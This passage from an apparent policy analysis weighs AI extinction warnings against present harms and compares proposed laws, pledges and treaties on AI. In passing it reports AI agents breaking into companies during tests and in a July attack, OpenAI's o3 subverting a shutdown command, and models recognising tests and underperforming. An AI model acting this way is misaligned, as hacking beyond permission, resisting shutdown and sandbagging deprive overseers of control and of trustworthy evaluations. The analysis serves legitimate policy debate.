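2. If it isn't, work out how much it would have to lower the risk to make up the difference.
3. Compare that reduction with a low, a middling and a high estimate of the total risk, and ask whether anyone can explain how the measure would achieve it.
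4. Ask how it could backfire, who would pay for it and how easily a later government could undo it.

Pandemic preparedness passes at the first step. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, even if AI never helps anyone make a virus. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues more broadly for measures of this kind because they distribute defences across society, whereas trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading relies on a single chokepoint.

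Suppose a measure that fails the first step would save 10,000 people from present harms, while the same money could pay for a health programme that is certain to save 50,000 lives. To match the programme, the measure has to save another 40,000 people in expectation, which means cutting the risk of extinction by about 1 in 200,000.

| Total risk of extinction | Share of it the measure must remove |
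|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 5% |

If supporters of the measure can show how it would plausibly remove a twentieth of the risk, it is worth taking anywhere in this range. If they can defend a reduction of only a thousandth, it is worth taking at a risk of 1 per cent but not at 0.1 per cent. An unsure legislator could then start with a smaller version that expires after two years unless Congress renews it, and use that time to find out whether it works.

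## Do the warnings distract the public or serve the companies?

Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper and later founded an institute that studies AI's effects on society. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says AI leaders are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable those systems are. She also accuses them of lobbying to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws.

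Her criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms and that the warnings serve the companies. These two objections need different evidence, because either could be right even if the other is wrong. A sincere warning could still distract people, and a cynical one could make them more alert to all of AI's dangers.

### Distraction from what?

Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* summarises a CNN interview in which Gebru said that talk of hypothetical future machines draws attention away from discrimination by algorithms, unexplained decisions and the power of a few large companies. The linguist Emily Bender adds environmental damage and exploited workers to the harms she considers neglected, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

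Other people who call the warnings a distraction want something different. Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, wants the industry to concentrate on practical engineering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has also called the idea of imminent human-level AI a distraction, but Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* places him among those who fear regulation will stifle the industry. A legislator who hears the warnings called a distraction should ask what the speaker wants done instead. Gebru wants the law enforced against AI companies, which Krishnan's camp hopes to avoid.

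### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from the harms AI does now. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

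One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated each kind of outcome. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause it "or be capable of causing" it, which mixes two questions. The later experiments therefore also asked how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of reading the headlines about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or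 four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

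If the headlines distracted people, the last three rows should show falls. The only fall was 0.42 points, in how significant people thought immediate harms would be. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, so it deserves some weight, but it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

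This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of months of alarming coverage. In the main results, participants also gave separate ratings, so they could raise one without lowering another, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to take something else off it. Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

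### Lawmakers' time and research money

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and his co-authors, reconstructs that institutional version. The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer the debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms.

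For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes attention from anything. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. They also point out that California's governor signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but grant that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing about existential risk.

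One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. That is a reason to check the paper's examples, which are public. The age of the examples is a bigger problem. California's veto may show only that the warnings didn't persuade the governor, in which case they couldn't have distracted him.

The autumn of 2026 is a harder test, and its evidence is mixed. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders raised AI's present harms as well as the risk of extinction. But Yeni Şafak reports that the legislation he said he looked forward to would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Neither measure would remove deepfakes, though a pause might save some jobs.

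To settle the question, someone would have to count hearings, bills and research grants before and after September 2026, and compare totals as well as shares. Suppose a committee used to spend ten hours a year on AI, all on present harms, and now spends 30, half on catastrophe. The share of time spent on present harms has halved, but the total has risen from ten hours to 15. Gebru's objection would be right about that committee only if it could have spent all 30 hours on present harms. Without the warnings, it might never have scheduled the extra 20.

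### What Americans say they fear

Polls differ widely on how many people fear extinction, mainly because their questions differ. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 per cent said there was a "high risk" of human extinction due to AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could be concerned about it without calling the risk high.

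The October poll is the more useful one here because it asked about several harms in the same way:

| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 33% |

A month after the warnings from inside Anthropic, Americans were about twice as likely to see a high risk to jobs as a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac's respondents were also much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Given these results, the public does not seem to have lost sight of more ordinary dangers.

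It is harder to say whether the events of the autumn changed people's minds. Job loss was still the main fear in August, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. By October hacking came first, which makes sense after AI agents broke into several companies that summer. But the two polls asked different questions, so the new order may not reflect a change of opinion.

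A Chapman University survey of Americans' fears doesn't show that fear of AI is rising, because Chapman had never asked specifically about AI before, as Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* explains. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes AI as climbing the ranks because two fears about it entered the top ten for the first time, with AI harming politics third and AI hurting the economy seventh. The survey took place from 7 to 21 April, months before the Hugging Face attack, but it provides a baseline if Chapman repeats the questions next spring.

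The best sign of a real shift is YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, but its title refers to concern about AI in general. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents thought AI was developing "too fast". That answer is also general, since they could have been thinking of extinction, their jobs or a nearby data centre.

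### What the companies could gain

Swoboda and his co-authors point out that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. But much of what would make an AI agent dangerous would also make it valuable, which isn't true of cigarettes. An investor who hears that a model can break into a bank's computer systems may conclude that it can also do the work of expensive engineers.

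GZERO Media describes two ways the companies can benefit. Warnings about all-powerful models build excitement before a share sale, and a slower pace helps companies that are struggling to finance and build enough data centres. It also says that leaders exaggerate, sometimes strategically and sometimes without realising it, but accepts that the underlying risks are real.

The investor Steve Eisman, who made money from the 2008 financial crisis, suspects a third motive. He told CNBC that AI companies have no "moats", or lasting advantages over rivals, and want to "manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Suppose a law requires safety audits that cost $50 million a year. The audits would use 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that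 earns $50 million. A law that covered only the most capable models would spare most start-ups, so testing Eisman's suspicion requires checking the wording of each bill.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing technology leaders' manifestos, believes that Dario Amodei is sincere. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for instance by making its rivals adopt the testing and auditing it already does. He also thinks Amodei's fears come second to his commercial ambitions, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

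The science writer Philip Ball explains the warnings without assuming that anyone is lying. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has drawn on old stories about intelligent machines to cultivate a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand. In this myth, the danger of what they build is proof of their genius, and they now seem to believe the myth themselves. In an earlier column, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. If he is right, AI researchers' sincerity does little to support what they say, because a workplace can teach people to believe that their work is world-changing, whether or not it is.

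### The share sale of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, about ten weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. The sale raised $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The warnings evidently didn't scare investors away, but we can't tell whether they helped, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them.

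Eleven days later Amodei announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model. If he had issued the warnings only to sell shares, he no longer needed them. A cynic could answer that Anthropic waited until it had the money to announce anything costly, and that it still has to consider its share price. Karpf's observation also still holds, because the company did not delay its share sale.

The supposed motives also conflict. A company that wants investors to expect rapid growth has little reason to encourage public demands for a ban on its most ambitious product. In the October poll, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society and about two-thirds opposed new data centres, which Anthropic needs. The warnings also had not produced the regulation that Eisman predicted. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police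 themselves. That outcome is much closer to what Gebru feared. But Amodei has since asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or bodies they license, so Anthropic says it wants more than self-policing.

### Warnings from people with less to gain

The companies didn't invent the idea that AI could destroy humanity. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to bring it about. The industry may have spread the idea and profited from it, which is a weaker charge than inventing it.

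Some of those who give the warning have also made sacrifices to do so. Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and Jacob Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that would soon have been his, though he kept a stake in OpenAI. Academics outside the companies have less at stake. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who once worked for Microsoft, discussed Coxon's warning in WEMU's *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity* (2026). He guessed that AI could already cause a disaster that harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and that one affecting billions could be years or even months away. But he doubted that AI could easily kill everyone. His view supports the claim that AI is a grave danger more than the claim that it threatens extinction.

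People who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Jensen Huang, who opposes a broad slowdown, runs Nvidia, which sells AI companies the chips they train their models on. Sara Hooker, who says in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that extinction doesn't keep her up at night, co-founded the AI start-up Adaption. Anyone who rejects Amodei's warnings because of his shares should reject Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

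Hooker asks why leaders who fear their own technology don't act on that fear in their daily work. In WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Coxon compares superintelligence to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which each company thinks it should claim before a rival does. This belief plausibly explains how honest people end up in the race, but it is also very convenient for anyone who wants to stay in it.

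Even if the warnings distract the public or serve the companies, they could still be true. A company can have a commercial reason to warn about a danger that is real, so finding out whether the warnings are true requires examining the evidence for the danger itself.

### When a company's motive matters

The motive behind a warning matters most when outsiders can't inspect the AI systems themselves. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is serious. A company that profits from alarm would announce the danger 90 per cent of the time if it were serious and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. Its announcement should raise her estimate only to about 14 per cent. A scientist with nothing to gain might give the same warning 60 per cent of the time if the danger were serious and 10 per cent if it weren't. That warning should raise her estimate to 40 per cent.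 If the company would announce the danger whatever it found, its announcement should not change her estimate at all.

This discount applies to a company's own claims, not to facts that others have established. Hugging Face found the July attack in its own records and disclosed it before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Britain's AI Security Institute reported attacks that agents carried out during its own tests.

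Evidence from inside a company deserves more caution. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as in 2025. This is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but Karpf quotes another writer, SE Gyges, who argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Karpf also expects outside evaluators who work at a company's offices for a fraction of its salaries to end up applying for jobs there. These doubts don't show that METR's estimate is wrong, but they are a reason for a second team, with access that the company can't withdraw, to repeat the work, especially when the result makes Anthropic look like a good investment.

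Claims by former employees need similar care. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thinks that constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's real problems worse, yet he defends Coxon against personal attacks. He values Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, because Coxon was there to hear it. Coxon's former jobs let him report firsthand that his colleagues fear extinction, but they don't prove his forecast that a future AI could hack any device on the planet.

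Companies can also mislead people by keeping quiet. In September, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Anthropic went through 141,000 test runs before it announced that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it declined to name. Google evidently expected publicity to do it some harm, which suggests that danger is not simply good advertising. Other companies may have made the same judgement about incidents that no newspaper has asked about. Legislators therefore have as much reason to demand the companies' records if they suspect exaggeration as if they suspect concealment.

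## Which measures answer which harm?

On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance told students in Alabama that worry about robots taking jobs in the future had distracted people from a threat to free speech "right here, in the present". He asked Congress to protect speech by law, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. The next day, Bernie Sanders warned the Senate about extinction, then about jobs, privacy, children and democracy, and again called for a ban on superintelligence.

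Both men compare a future danger with present ones, but the comparison doesn't show whether the law either of them wants would reduce any of the harms. A legislator can find out by asking, for every proposal, which step of the argument or present harm it addresses, who would enforce it, what it would cost and how it could fail.

### How politicians use the contrast

On 14 September President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). In another post that day he predicted that AI and data centres would drive economic development more than oil or the internet. After the November elections he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

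Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 15 September that the president meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. That is consistent with Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction, which allows for nearly a 90 per cent chance of survival. Johnson could be right about what will probably happen even if the risk is intolerable.

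Vance is harder to classify. In an interview on 14 September he said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life and was much more worried about a slow erosion of privacy (Arvinte, 2026, *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*). That week he also told AI companies that if they were building Frankenstein's monster they should stop, instead of asking the government to regulate them (Antena 3, *„Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă”*). *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he called their requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". But a company that took his advice would be stopping alone while its rivals carried on, which is the reason companies give for not stopping.

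Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, also a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack. He has introduced a bill that would impose new liability requirements on AI developers and operators, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. With liability, he doesn't have to choose between addressing present and future harms, because a company would pay for whichever kind it caused.

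In Britain, Andy Burnham used a present harm to support a warning about the future. On 30 November he told MPs about the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and said the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point. He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it remained "highly uncertain". The institute also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

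Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four aims: people can step in when AI goes wrong, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. Every government could sign that list, partly because it doesn't yet include consequences for developers who ignore it.

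European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the 2023 extinction statement in her State of the Union speech that September, but many of the EU's rules concern present harms such as biased hiring. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that AI threatened national security, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message*. He could have meant foreign hackers or unrest at home, so the warning isn't evidence that Beijing fears extinction. Trump cites Xi Jinping as an opponent of restricting AI.

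### Sanders's ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled their bill on 23 September. It targets Carlsmith's first premise, since agents can't seek power if nobody builds them. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

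Under the bill, people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be ordered to dissolve, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that the department would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

Penalties like these require a clear definition, but the bill's definition is unclear. According to a summary, the bill covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Frontier models arguably qualify already if the comparison is with an average person, but if it is with the best expert in every field, a company could argue for years that its model falls short. The ban also extends to dangerous capabilities such as subverting a shutdown command, which OpenAI's o3 did in a 2025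 test, although o3 is not generally considered superintelligent.

It is also uncertain how long the pause would last, because it would end only when the department was running and had its rules in place. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by approving weak rules, and a Congress that wouldn't fund the department could prolong it indefinitely. The current American testing body has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of that of Britain's institute, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It would take years to turn a body that small into a department able to inspect every frontier developer.

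The ban could also fail if somebody built superintelligence abroad. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but it can't make other countries agree. The ban would do little about most present harms, since people could keep using today's models.

### Making companies pay

Krishnan reports that liability was one of the main demands at the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. METR's president testified there that detailed human supervision of agents is often impossible. A court might therefore have to decide whether a company is at fault for failing to supervise its agents or for deploying agents that nobody could supervise.

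Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has drafted one answer, the CLAIM Act. It would make a developer liable when its AI causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Laws against hacking usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the July attack on Hugging Face. Under Trahan's rule, Hugging Face could sue over what the agents did without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

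Liability works well for present harms that have an identifiable victim and a traceable cause. The parents of Bowen Wan are already suing over ChatGPT's alleged advice on epilepsy medication, and a clearer law might have made their case simpler. Liability is much less useful to people who never learn that a computer refused them a loan, and it does not help workers whom an employer lawfully declined to hire.

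Liability doesn't fully deter a company from risking a catastrophe, because the company can't pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue it if humanity died out. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can lose only its own $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what preventing the damage would be worth to everyone.

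Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and says that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. He doesn't think liability is enough without regulation. thezvi, who often criticises him, agrees on both points.

### The White House Accord and Anthropic's delay

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). These measures could help with failures like those of July, since an auditor might have asked why OpenAI let a test continue after an alarm. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment.

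Anthropic's promises of 30 November are also voluntary, but more specific. Besides the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, the company has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

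Anthropic has postponed only one stage of work on one model, though Common Dreams (2026) and some other outlets called this a halt to development. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent that day, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost much.

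Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* points out that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommends. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of this research for about 12 per cent of that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out for 50 to 75 per cent. Researchers could use the previous model in the meantime, so either wait would slow progress by less than those percentages.

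### Amodei's five principles and the capability thresholds

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing, which would hold back capabilities until safety catches up.

The first two would require companies to assess a model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would check the results. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as public release. This matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, so a law that applied only once a model was on sale would not have covered them.

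thezvi doubts that the assessments would have any teeth. A company that wanted to could write a report that satisfied the form and revealed nothing. He says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually works by. Much would depend on who reads the reports and whether they can reject them.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with an employee's access, much as some banking supervisors work inside banks. They could check whether a company keeps promises that can't be verified from outside, such as the 14-day wait. But thezvi reports that companies have so far withheld full access from evaluators to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can't confirm the wait unless they can see which model the research team is using.

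Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed capability thresholds. Amodei's fifth principle is similar and would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety. For example, regulators might bar a model able to take over a hardened network such as Zero Energy from use until monitors can reliably detect any misbehavior. Unlike a fixed ban, a threshold lets development continue if the safety work succeeds.

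Thresholds depend on tests, and tests have become outdated quickly. Within a few months, Claude Mythos Preview exceeded what METR's tasks could measure, and a model that recognises a test might score below its ability. Capability is also easiest to measure after training, when a dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have a related idea, evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Someone would have to decide when to move such a limit, and a company with a model just above it would have a strong incentive to push for a higher one.

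### Laws that already exist

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, very little for a company that has just raised $81 billion. Illinois's audit law addresses a different weakness, which is that a published plan is worth little if nobody outside the company checks whether staff follow it.

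Reporting deadlines are counted from when a company learns of an incident. OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack the day after discovering it, so a 72-hour rule would not have made it disclose sooner. Such a rule would have more effect on a company that knows about an incident and doesn't report it.

The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots and agents run on. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's. But most of these duties apply to models that companies put on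 the European market, so they might not cover an unreleased research model.

An EU ban on AI-made sexual images of children and of people who haven't consented took effect on 2 December 2026, the day of Sanders's speech. Analysts can count this harm, and officials can check whether an app that makes such images has been withdrawn. The ban will do less about offenders who run open-weight models on their own computers. The amendments that introduced it also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Job applicants whom such software wrongly rejects will therefore wait longer for protection.

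### A channel to Beijing

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue. The channel costs almost nothing and would be useful if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank. Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But neither government can report an incident it hasn't noticed, and both may prefer to hide one that reveals what their models can do. The Common Dreams opinion piece *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* criticizes the summit for producing little of substance on AI. That criticism is fair if the aim was to slow AI development, since the channel doesn't limit what either country builds.

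### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it acts on | Who enforces it | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban | Whether highly capable agents get built | A new federal department and the courts | Delayed benefits during a pause of unknown length | Unclear definition; development abroad |
| Product liability | Present harms with a victim who can sue | Courts | Lawsuits and more cautious products | Damage exceeds what a company can pay |
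| White House Accord | Careless testing and missed alarms | Nobody | Small | Companies ignore it |
| Amodei's five principles | Misaligned agents; recursive self-improvement | Agencies and licensed testers | Slower releases; exposure of trade secrets | Empty reports; evaluators with too little access |
| Capability thresholds | Capabilities that outrun safety | A regulator, if they become law | Finished models that nobody may use | Tests date, or models hide what they can do |
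| New York and Illinois laws | Concealed incidents; unchecked safety plans | State officials | Paperwork and audits | Small fines; incidents nobody notices |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Serious risks from models on the market | European Commission | Compliance; later releases in Europe | Unreleased models escape |
| EU ban on intimate imagery | Sexual deepfakes | Mainly national authorities | Small | Offenders run their own models |
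| US–China incident channel | Escalation after an incident | Nobody | Small | One side stays silent |

These measures would do little to help young people who can't find a first job, or to change how officers approve air strikes in 20 seconds. They also wouldn't stop a bank from gradually losing the ability to lend without AI, because every system in that case works as its owner intends. Requiring essential services to keep enough trained staff to run without AI would address the bank's problem directly, but it would be expensive every year, and no one would see the benefit until something broke.

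### The case against slowing down

The most influential argument in Washington against slowing down is that China would catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead if China didn't slow down too. In September he hoped that slowing down would give safety researchers "an extra year or two". By his figures, the United States would lose its entire lead if it alone slowed down by that much.

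Amodei proposes widening the American lead by keeping advanced chips out of China, and he backs three bills on exports and chip security. He also proposes bringing China into an agreement, though he admits that checking its compliance would be hard. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the test is whether China could advance the frontier by itself rather than follow. If Chinese developers depend partly on copying American advances, slowing American development would slow them too.

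AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a case for starting with domestic regulation, although the group's own long-term plan puts an international agreement first. Starting at home has a practical advantage, because a country that has learned to inspect its own companies can show others how the inspections work. The risk is that an international agreement never follows. Analysts who spoke to CBS News think distrust between the US and Chinese governments is itself a danger, since each races because it expects the other to (CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*).

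If AI would save lives, delaying it also means more people die. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But slowing frontier training doesn't take existing models away from medical researchers. How many deaths a delay would cause therefore depends on how much of the expected progress needs a more capable model and how much needs clinical trials, which take years anyway. Nobody has good figures for this.

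Promises to slow down are also hard to verify. Outsiders can't see when a company starts pretraining or which model its researchers are using. If one company waits and its rival only claims to, the company that waits falls behind. Large data centres are difficult to hide, so governments could count the chips in them, but it is harder to tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. This difficulty is a strong objection to relying on voluntary pledges, and a reason to want embedded evaluators whom a company can't dismiss.

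Vance objects that an agreement between competing companies to release products more slowly looks like a cartel, and he opposes any arrangement that would shield them from antitrust law. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. A law that binds every company equally avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't require a private agreement.

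Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act as agents, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models. That is a good reason to slow down now instead of earlier, but only if companies spend the time on safety. One way to judge a slowdown would be to check whether monitors catch more misbehaviour at the end of it than at the start.

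Sanders wants to stop AI development rather than slow it down, though he admits his critics may be right that AI will turn out well. "I would rather be safe than sorry," he told the Senate. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi notes that only the first reason would disappear if every country paused together, and asks Amodei to say whether he would support a pause then. His answer would show whether he disagrees with Sanders about competition with China or about how dangerous AI is.

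### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control the committees. The National Law Review's analysis predicts hearings on safety incidents and model testing early in 2027. Leading House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies don't have to agree, but from January a committee could subpoena the records.

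Passing laws will be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats also disagree about what they want. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence on the first day of the new Congress, and Casar endorsed her demand. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Her plan is closer to Amodei's than to Sanders's.

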